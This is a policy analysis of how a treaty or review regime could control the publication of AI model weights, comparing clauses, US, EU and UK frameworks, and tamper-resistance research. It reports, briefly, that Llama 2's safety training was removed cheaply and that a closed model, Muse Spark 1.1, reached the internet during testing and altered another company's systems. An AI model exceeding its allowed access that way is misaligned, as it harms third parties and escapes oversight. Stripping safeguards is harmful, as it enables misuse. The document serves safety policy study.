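A treaty could list a model's weights while the developer holds every copy, and drop them at release. It would still need a clause that defines release and sets out what happens afterwards, and much of its practical effect would depend on the wording. The four clauses below are illustrations, not anyone's proposal, and the assessments of how they would work are also illustrative. They assume a treaty that requires anyone holding listed weights to keep them secure and get a licence before passing them on.

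- (a) Exit: "Weights cease to be listed once they are available to the public. Publishing them is not a transfer under this Treaty."
- (b) Approval: "The first publication of listed weights is a transfer and requires prior approval. Only weights that were public before this Treaty, or that were published with approval, are exempt."
- (c) Floating: "This Treaty lists only the weights of models more capable than the best model whose weights are public. Publishing weights is not a transfer under this Treaty."
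- (d) Permanent: "Listed weights remain listed after any publication, theft or loss. No person may hold or transfer them without a licence."

All four clauses resemble national rules. The exit clause follows the general US rule on published technology. The approval clause resembles China's draft, which treats a first upload as an export, except that Chinese officials would grant the licence automatically. The floating clause copies the sliding test in the rescinded US entry on weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes that test as letting the scale "float upwards" with published models. The permanent clause applies the US rule on printable gun files to AI models.

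The table lists the duties that would survive under each clause after a listed model became public in four different ways.

| How the weights become public | (a) Exit | (b) Approval | (c) Floating | (d) Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved release | None | Only the developer's duty to keep any conditions of the approval | None, and closed models that are no better leave the list too | Every user needs a licence, unless the approval licenses everyone |
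| Unapproved release by a developer in a member state | None, because the release was lawful | The developer is in breach; hosts and users need licences | None, and closed models that are no better leave the list too | The developer is in breach; hosts and users need licences |
| Theft, then a leak | None on the copies; the developer may answer for poor security | The thief is in breach and the developer may answer for poor security; hosts and users need licences | None on the copies; the developer may answer for poor security; closed models that are no better leave the list | The thief is in breach and the developer may answer for poor security; hosts and users need licences |
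| Release from a non-member | None | Hosts and users in member states need licences; the foreign developer owes nothing | None, and members' closed models that are no better leave the list | Hosts and users in member states need licences; the foreign developer owes nothing |

The approval and permanent clauses give the same result in every row except the first. The approval clause exempts new releases only if someone approved them, so a leaked or foreign model stays on the list and everyone who downloads it holds a controlled item. Drafters who chose this clause as the moderate option would still get permanent listing for any model released without approval.

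### Escape by publication

Under the exit clause, a developer that cannot get a licence for one customer can publish the weights for everyone. A member government could use the same route to give a listed model to an ally outside the treaty. It could not license the transfer, but it could ask the developer to post the weights for the ally to download.

How often this would happen depends on how much a company would lose by publishing and how dangerous it thinks its model is. A company that earns billions from a closed model would lose much of that business by publishing it, so it probably would not do so to get around one refusal. The exit clause works less well on a company that would lose little, either because its model is only slightly better than the best free one or because its strategy is to publish anyway. Özcan and colleagues also point out that one company can publish, with minimal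 evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Even a short or accidental posting might be enough to trigger the exit clause. Microsoft left WizardLM-2 online for only about a day, but users had saved it by then. A similar mistake with a listed model would end the controls on it for good. A developer could also post the weights on purpose and call it a mistake, and an investigator would struggle to prove that it was deliberate.

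### When one release frees other models

The floating clause has the same weakness and another, because each release also changes the status of unpublished models. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, it matched the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. If a treaty had used that index for a floating clause, the weights of Fable 5.1 and every weaker closed model would have left the list that day.

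There is a reasonable argument for this, since a buyer who could not get Fable 5.1 could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. But two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in a particular skill. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, nearly equalled Opus 4.6 in science but was well behind it in programming. If drafters want a floating threshold, they should at least set separate ones for cyber skills and biology, so that the release of a model that writes good essays does not lift controls on one that is much better at breaking into networks.

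Someone also has to make the comparison. Under the US entry, exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, according to ArentFox Schiff. They could also ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to decide. A treaty would need a body that both the United States and China trusted, and its rankings would determine which companies could sell their weights abroad.

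Theft is the worst case for this clause. If a thief posted the best closed model online, every other closed model would come off the list, including those that companies had kept secure. Drafters could prevent this by counting only approved releases when they set the threshold. The treaty would then control some closed models weaker than a leaked one, which is a little futile but less harmful than letting one theft end controls on all of them.

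### Listing weights permanently

The permanent clause avoids both of these failures, but almost nobody could enforce it in full. If a popular model leaked, hundreds of thousands of people in a member state might hold a controlled file. The state would probably ignore nearly all of them, and the few it prosecuted could fairly complain that they had been chosen arbitrarily. The clause would also hinder defenders more than attackers, because criminals would not apply for licences. If GLM 5.2 had been on a permanent list, Hugging Face would have needed a licence before using it to investigate the July attack.

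Permanent listing is useful because it puts a duty on companies that regulators can find. A treaty could keep only that duty by adding a sentence to the approval clause: "Weights published without approval remain listed only for persons who host them for download or offer them as a service." Individuals could then legally keep their copies. The developer would still be in breach, and would benefit less commercially from publishing because large platforms in member states could not offer the model.

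This version would give a developer a reason to disguise an unapproved release as a theft. Holding developers responsible for every leak would remove that incentive, but it would also punish a company whose weights a foreign intelligence service stole despite good security. A fairer rule would exempt developers from penalties if they showed they had met a security standard, which the treaty would have to define.

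Releases from non-member states would need a separate decision. The treaty body could approve such a model after its release if the model added little to what was already public. If the body refused, companies in member states could not host the model or sell access to it, while their competitors elsewhere could. Members might accept that disadvantage for one dangerous model, but they would find it hard to keep accepting it if strong models were released every few months.

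### The rush to publish before the list

A treaty that exempts weights already public also creates a deadline for releasing others. ChinaTalk observes that China's draft gives companies an incentive to rush out models above the thresholds before the rule is final.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro midway through the draft's comment period. The timing fits ChinaTalk's prediction but is weak evidence for it, because Moonshot had published Kimi K3 only a few months earlier and may have been keeping to its schedule. Chinese developers also have less reason to hurry than the draft's restrictions suggest, because they expect automatic licences for open releases. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to hurry under a treaty that might refuse approval.

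A treaty would also give developers more time. China's ministries allowed a month for comments, but governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force. Negotiators would have to discuss thresholds during that period, and any developer with a model above the likely threshold could publish it while that was still legal. The public capability floor might then rise faster than it would have without the negotiations.

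An earlier cut-off date would help. If the approval clause exempted only weights that were public when the negotiations were announced, later releases would gain nothing from the exemption. Developers would object that they had broken no law when they published, and governments would have to deal with models that many people had downloaded in good faith. Applying the earlier date only to hosts and commercial services would make it less unfair. When they announce the talks, the main AI powers could also agree to pause releases above the proposed threshold. China did something similar on a small scale by requiring companies to register exports from the day it published its draft.

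### What eight more months would buy

Suppose the treaty worked and the open-weight lag grew from four months to twelve, while the best closed models kept improving by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, about the recent rate. With a lag of L months, the best public model would be 14 × L/12 points behind the best closed one.

A four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 4.7 points, and a twelve-month lag to a gap of 14. The treaty would therefore keep the public floor 9.3 points lower than it would otherwise be, a little more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Once the lag had settled at twelve months, published models would again improve by 14 points a year, so the treaty would in effect delay them once, by eight months.

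The value of that pause depends on how long defenders need. If they need D months after a closed model's release to prepare for its capabilities, people with open-weight models have D − L months to exploit those capabilities before defenders are ready, or none if L is larger than D.

| Time defenders need | Months of exposure with a 4-month lag | Months of exposure with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
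| 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 | 0 |
| 18 months | 14 | 6 |

Lengthening the lag from four months to a year makes no difference to defenders who can prepare within four months, as a browser maker might when fixing a known flaw. Defenders who need between four months and a year would no longer be exposed. A hospital that has to replace old equipment may need more than a year, and would still be exposed, but for eight months less.

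The calculation assumes that defenders can use the closed model from the day of its release. If its developer gives them access late, they lose part of the benefit. The eight months would also hold back researchers and small companies, who would wait just as long as criminals for a better open model.

### Countries outside the treaty

The effective lag is the shortest one among all the countries whose developers publish. If members held back for twelve months but developers in a non-member state published models nine months behind the frontier, everyone would have access to those models. The treaty would then add five months to the original lag instead of eight, and reduce the floor by 5.8 points instead of 9.3. None of the four clauses changes this, because they place no duties on non-members.

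The delay a treaty could achieve therefore depends on who joins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses about a halt in development, not a limit on publishing. A developer that catches up may still keep its weights private, so the delay could be longer for open releases.

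It could also be shorter, because a developer can start from weights that are already public. DeepSeek turned DeepSeek-V3 into the much stronger R1 with only about a fifth more computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 operations, so the additional training took roughly 6 × 10^23. At the chip speeds they assume, 100 Nvidia H100 chips could do that in about ten weeks. So a country that could never train a frontier model might still improve a published one, if it had people who knew how.

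Members could respond by restricting chips, as the same draft treaty does. It presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent computing from data centres in member states, where inspectors would monitor how customers used the chips. A stricter version could end that access. A country can also cooperate without joining. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities, and the draft suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

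If trade restrictions and sanctions failed, the draft would let members sabotage or even bomb a data centre to prevent superintelligence, by which it means AI capable of destroying humanity. Most governments would find it very hard to justify such an attack over an open-weight model with somewhat better cyber skills. An attack could also only stop the training, because destroying the data centre would not remove copies of weights that a non-member had already published.

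### What published drafts do about weights

The draft by Scher and colleagues is one of the few full treaty texts on advanced AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. The draft limits the number of operations that anyone may use for training, but it has no list of weights and no ban on publishing them.

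| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |
| Any permitted training above 10^22 | Needs a report in advance and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Any training below 10^22 | No approval needed |

In the draft's notes, Scher and colleagues consider it "not feasible" to stop people from using released weights, but think that governments can prevent large modifications. The 10^23 limit on further training is meant to do that. The rescinded US entry allowed at least 250 times as much further training of a published model before the result could need a licence. DeepSeek's R1 upgrade would have exceeded MIRI's limit about sixfold.

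Small modifications would remain legal, including some that matter. Removing Llama 2's safety training, for example, cost less than $200. Even if $200 rented an H100 for 100 hours, the chip would perform only about 3.6 × 10^20 operations, far below the level at which the draft requires a report. The draft would therefore do little to stop people from removing safeguards from published models.

Its limit on larger modifications also has a gap, because groups of up to 16 H100s could stay outside monitored facilities. By the draft's figures, 16 of these chips perform about 10^22 operations a week, so they would reach the 10^23 limit in about ten weeks and could exceed it without an inspector noticing. But their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory is too little even to hold Kimi K3 compressed to 4 bits per weight, so the gap is more useful for modifying smaller open-weight models.

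For new models, the cap would do more than a rule on releases could. At 10^24 operations, a developer would have about a twentieth of the computing that went into the largest Chinese models. The draft could keep the capability of publicly available models close to its present level without a rule on publishing them. This would not last if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about 2.7 years a model trained at the cap could match one that needs 2 × 10^25 operations today, since 3^2.7 is roughly 20. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, and the draft forbids members to publish such research once the treaty body has prohibited it.

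A developer that stayed within the limits could apparently publish its model freely. The treaty body could test the model, but under the draft it would use the results to decide whether to change the limits, not whether to allow the release. The draft would help even less if someone secretly trained and published a forbidden model, because its main aim is to prevent dangerous models from existing.

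An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also begins its controls at training, and proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A treaty that begins at training avoids the problem of defining publication. It also requires far more of governments, since it would stop their own companies from building better closed models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Governments might more easily accept a treaty that restricted only releases, because their companies could keep building and selling closed models.

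Breaches of a release rule would also be easier to detect, because anyone can see a published model, while finding a secret training run requires chip records, inspections and perhaps spies. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) similarly argues that US–Chinese cooperation should start with open-weight models, because researchers in any country can download them and check them against a shared standard. But by the time inspectors could establish that a published model broke the standard, people would already have copies of it.

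Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a training threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would last 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve it. A weights treaty could use the same power to delay a particular release while experts examined the model. That would be much faster than amending the chemical weapons schedules, but it would work only if the developer had to announce the release in advance.

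### The US–Chinese dialogue

MIRI's suggestions for immediate action include working with China on standards for open-weight models that could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The American and Chinese governments now have a forum where they could do this. Its public statements do not appear to mention open-weight models, although American officials have raised two closely related subjects.

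At talks in Switzerland in 2024, American officials hoped to discuss the danger of AI systems escaping human control, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". A rule on open releases could easily look like a trap to them, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models and American companies keep their best models closed.

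Before President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, US media reported that the AI agenda included the misuse of open-source tools by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The Wire China notes that neither government confirmed this. During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the countries would set up a "protocol", in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Taken literally, this aim rules out publishing the weights of such models. But Bessent was speaking shortly after Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release, and he may have been thinking mainly of theft.

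The September summit in Washington produced something narrower, an agreement between the leaders to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to work out how to notify each other of serious incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers, but not to agree on comprehensive AI rules. One of them, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report incidents at home. Such reporting would work less well for open-weight models, because their developers usually cannot see how people use them.

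In November, Bessent said that the United States expected to exchange best practices with China "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Those models could include open-weight ones, but exchanging best practices would not oblige either country to stop a release.

The leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has been promoting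 open-source AI to developing countries, and earlier in the year he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

A treaty that could refuse an open release would conflict with both positions. Shared pre-release tests would be easier to reconcile with them, because each government could decide for itself how to act on the results. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

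## Could review before release replace a list?

Review before release could replace most of the functions of a control list and make fewer mistakes. A list treats every model above its threshold alike. Under review, the threshold only determines which models must be examined, and the decision to publish depends on test results. Review would still need a threshold, though, and hosting sites would need a record of the models that reviewers had refused, which would itself be a short list of controlled weights.

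### From trigger to decision

The trigger for review should be something a developer knows before anyone tests the model, such as its training compute or its size. Without such a trigger, there would be more models than reviewers could handle. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A developer that expected to cross the threshold would tell the reviewer during training, so the reviewer would have time to prepare.

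This threshold can be much lower than one for a ban, because a harmless model that crosses it only has to be tested. If 20 models a year cross it and two are too dangerous to publish, a ban on publishing listed weights would stop all 20. A review that catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly fails one in ten harmless ones would, on average, stop 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones a year, and the other 16.2 harmless models could be published. It would also let through an average of one dangerous model every five years. That might be acceptable if the danger is more attacks on poorly protected networks, but probably not if it is a pandemic.

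The trigger should also not depend on how the developer plans to release the model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's mistake let the closed version 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this plan should exempt it from the tests 1.1 had to pass.

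Testing follows notification and mainly covers the skills that could do the most harm, such as cyberattacks and work on biological weapons. Özcan and colleagues recommend the safety case, a format that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on. The developer makes precise claims about the model, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence is sufficient. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters because test results are often unclear. For example, Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points wide.

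Someone then has to decide whether to allow the release. Today that is usually the developer, which knows the model best but gains from releasing it. A government body or an international panel would be more independent, but would need skilled staff and access to the model. Whoever decides can apply an absolute limit on dangerous abilities or consider how much the release adds to what is already public. The rules also need a deadline and a default outcome if the reviewer misses it. A developer can exploit default approval by submitting its model when the reviewers are busiest, while default refusal could let an underfunded reviewer block releases without examining them.

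| Decision | Suitable for a model that | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Stays below the limit even after modification | Nobody can reverse it |
| Delay | Has abilities that defenders can prepare for in a known time | Achieves nothing if defenders don't use the time |
| Release of a weaker version | Is dangerous because of knowledge the developer can leave out | Users may put the knowledge back |
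| Refusal | Exceeds the limit in a way that nobody can fix | A developer elsewhere may publish an equally capable model |

A developer refused permission to publish a model could still sell hosted access to it, so it would lose less from a refusal than from a ban on the model. Governments could also reward developers for going through a review. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting American AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

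### Why open weights need stricter tests

A reviewer can test a hosted model together with the filters and monitoring around it, and the developer can repair a weak safeguard later. Published weights have only the safeguards trained into them, which users can remove and the developer can no longer repair.

Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through ordinary further training, often without standard evaluations detecting it. A review of an open release therefore can't rely much on the model's refusals.

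The review also has to allow for later improvements. If C is the model's measured ability, m is the most that people are likely to add to it and L is the limit, the reviewer should approve the release only if C + m is below L. For a hosted model, m can be small because the developer can restrict access if the model turns out to be more capable than expected. For an open model, m has to cover everything people may do with the weights for years after release.

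DeepSeek's upgrade from V3 to R1 raised the score on Epoch AI's index from 133.1 to 142.2. A reviewer with a limit of 140 who tested only V3 would have approved it, and the upgrade would have passed the limit within five months. A margin of 10 points would have blocked V3, but it would also have blocked some models that nobody ever improved that much.

A reviewer can modify an open model before measuring what it can do. Critics sometimes argue that reviewing open models is pointless because an attacker will use a modified copy that nobody has tested, but that objection applies only to tests of safeguards. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also get around the safety features of closed models through distillation or further training. That comparison is rather weak, since distillation produces a different model and a company can shut down its own fine-tuning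 service.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI carried out such a review before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the model, whose larger version has 117 billion weights, as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

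The retrained models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, "High" means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The researchers also compared the retrained models with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biological tests, an existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any retraining. The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public, but not substantially.

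Outside experts, including the testing organisations METR and SecureBio, reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a new test on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures because the model might have seen the questions in older tests during training.

OpenAI's study is probably the best public example of how to test weights before release, but it was not an independent review. OpenAI chose the tests and the limit, decided how much effort to put into them, and made the release decision. The study covered only two kinds of misuse, and its comparison with o3 is only as good as OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was safe enough. The result could also become too optimistic as people find better training methods that a 2025 test could not include.

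Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. They also report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards soon appeared. These versions don't show that OpenAI was wrong to publish, because OpenAI had assumed in its test that people would make them.

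### Can safeguards survive modification?

If a safeguard could survive determined retraining, a developer could publish a strong model without its dangerous capabilities. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the text they had filtered out as related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

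The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering still substantially limited what the models learned, and its protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

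That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens isn't a lot of training. By the usual formula, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million operations, or about 1.2 × 10^19. One Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do that in about nine hours. The experiment shows that filtering can stop someone with a small budget, but not whether it can stop a well-funded group. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool, so filtering is more useful against people who don't know where to find the material than against those who already have it.

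*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual pieces of text instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models were about as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, and the effect grew with model size. But even these models were tiny compared with the leading open-weight ones.

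Another 2026 study, *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Some defences held up better than others. The study is useful to a reviewer mainly because it applies the same measures to every model, whereas earlier studies used such different tests that their claims were hard to compare.

Cyber skills are harder to filter out. Finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as repairing it, so a developer that removed one skill would damage the other. For now, a reviewer could reasonably give a filtered model some credit in biology, provided that someone had tried to restore the missing knowledge with a realistic budget. The reviewer would have little basis for giving similar credit in cybersecurity.

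### The US framework

The current US review comes from a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A classified benchmark of cyber skills triggers the review, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are "covered". A developer can ask about a model still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

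All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly gives officials no authority to require a licence for publishing a model. The benchmark covers only cyber skills. Biological and chemical risks come under separate voluntary agreements between developers and the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The order does not mention open weights. Forlini (2026) reported that officials dealt with them in a more detailed framework, which they discussed with companies on 4 August and the White House did not plan to publish. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

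Press reports of the August meeting agree that open models are exempt but stress different countries. Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal report, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), describes an exemption for American models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials also exempted Chinese ones. The accounts are compatible, because Ramkumar's sources said that only makers of closed American models are asked to submit them under the framework. But both reports rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't check them against the framework's text.

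The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models. No later announcement appears to confirm the change. If it happens, many open-source developers will start at a disadvantage because officials left most of them out of the preview, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

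As reported, the framework provides for review of models that developers can still withdraw and exempts those they can't. The exemption is understandable as industrial policy, since the administration wants to support American open models and can't make Chinese companies volunteer, but it is hard to justify as a way to reduce risk.

The government also has little capacity to test more models. CAISI, the centre that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its results, so other governments can't use them.

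Since September, the administration has relied more on companies to check themselves. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The six include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open models, but no Chinese developer. The auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' models, but the published commitments don't require the companies to wait for the auditors' approval before releasing a model.

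### The EU's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a compulsory review. Its threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, probably covers the largest Chinese open-weight models, which the rescinded US entry would not have covered. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An open licence can excuse developers of less powerful models from some paperwork, but it doesn't excuse anyone from these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological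 and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model among the risks that developers must consider.

Some of these duties fit open models poorly. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once the developer has published them, and the developer may never hear about the incidents it should report. For open models, the Act is therefore useful mainly for what it requires developers to do before release.

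The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer with a powerful open model could face a fine that is large compared with its income.

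The Act lets the Commission order a model recalled. For published weights, an order could make European hosts remove the file and European companies stop offering the model, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. The threat of exclusion from the market is therefore much more useful before a release than after.

Even so, a developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission to examine or approve a model before publishing it. The Commission began its examinations on 29 August with formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a preliminary step. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to choose its cases carefully.

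Derivative models are another weak point. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on responsibility for a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's upgrade from V3 to R1 used about a fifth. If another company made an equally large improvement to an open-weight model above the threshold, it would probably not have to assess the result as a new model.

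| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Classified cyber benchmark | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Agreement with the developer |
| Open-weight models | Reportedly exempt | Included if they pose systemic risk | Institute has tested several after release |
| Who tests | Government, if the developer agrees | Developer; the Commission can also run tests | AISI |
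| Power to stop a release | None under the June order | Can restrict the EU market | None |

China's proposed automatic licence would give officials a record of each open release and an occasion to act on it, but normally nobody would have to examine the model.

### Releasing weights in tiers

A reviewer could approve options between full publication and none. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose that developers give wider access as they show that a model is safer. Most models would remain fully open. If a model is above a set safety threshold but still valuable to science, the developer could let approved researchers download the weights, in the way that UK Biobank shares medical data. Other users could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept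 that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

| Access | What the user gets | If one user breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The weights, without checks | The developer can do almost nothing |
| Verified download | The weights, after checks on identity and security | A single leak can make the model public |
| Sandbox | Answers and experiments, but no weights | The operator can cut the user off |

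The middle tier, verified downloads, is the weakest, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. If each approved user has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, through carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 users (1 − 0.999^50) and about 63% with 1,000. Verified downloads therefore suit a small group, or a model whose leak would be unfortunate but not disastrous.

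A sandbox is safer and could support much of the research that people now do with open weights, if the operator lets users inspect the model's internals and train it further. It would not help a company that wants to keep its data on its own machines, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. It also costs money to run, and Özcan and colleagues expect developers who believe in openness to pay for it. A company that publishes weights because doing so is cheap and attracts users may not agree to pay.

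A model could also move between tiers over time. A developer might begin with a sandbox, move to verified downloads after six months and publish the weights once defenders had fixed the flaws the model could exploit. Because this delay is temporary, it is easier to defend than a refusal to publish.

### What a treaty would add

A national review can cover a country's own developers and market. A treaty could add common tests, so that two governments don't disagree about the same weights as widely as DeepSeek and CAISI did about V4 Pro. Members would have to agree on which abilities to test, how much retraining to try and what score counts as a failure. They should also keep the questions secret. The United States and China could each write half of the questions and let the other side run the full set on its own developers' models.

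US export law could make even this difficult. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that showing controlled biological information to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even inside the United States. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. Some of the information can go to citizens of Australia Group countries without a licence, but China isn't a member. Bloomfield and colleagues want a general exception for approved testers, limited to people from low-risk countries. A treaty with China would need a wider exception, or each country would have to run the biological tests alone and share only the scores.

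The second addition would be mutual recognition, under which members accept each other's reviews, so a developer goes through only one. Developers would choose the most lenient reviewer. To prevent this, the treaty could allow any member to demand a second test within a fixed time.

Such cooperation can be fragile, even between allies. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to wait for an American review first. A few weeks later, Britain's AI minister announced that the institute would have access after all, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He warned that a country relying on others' technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.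 A treaty could give the institute a right to this access, which still depends on voluntary agreements with developers (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Members would also need rules to protect unreleased weights during testing. To find out what a model can do after retraining, testers need either the file or very deep access to it. Theft would be more serious if the model then failed review, because the thief would have weights that the reviewers consider too dangerous to publish, whereas a model that passed would have become public anyway. A testing centre that stored many unreleased models would be an attractive target. Testers could reduce the risk by working on the developer's machines and never taking a copy. They could record the file's hash when they finish and check later that the developer had published the same file.

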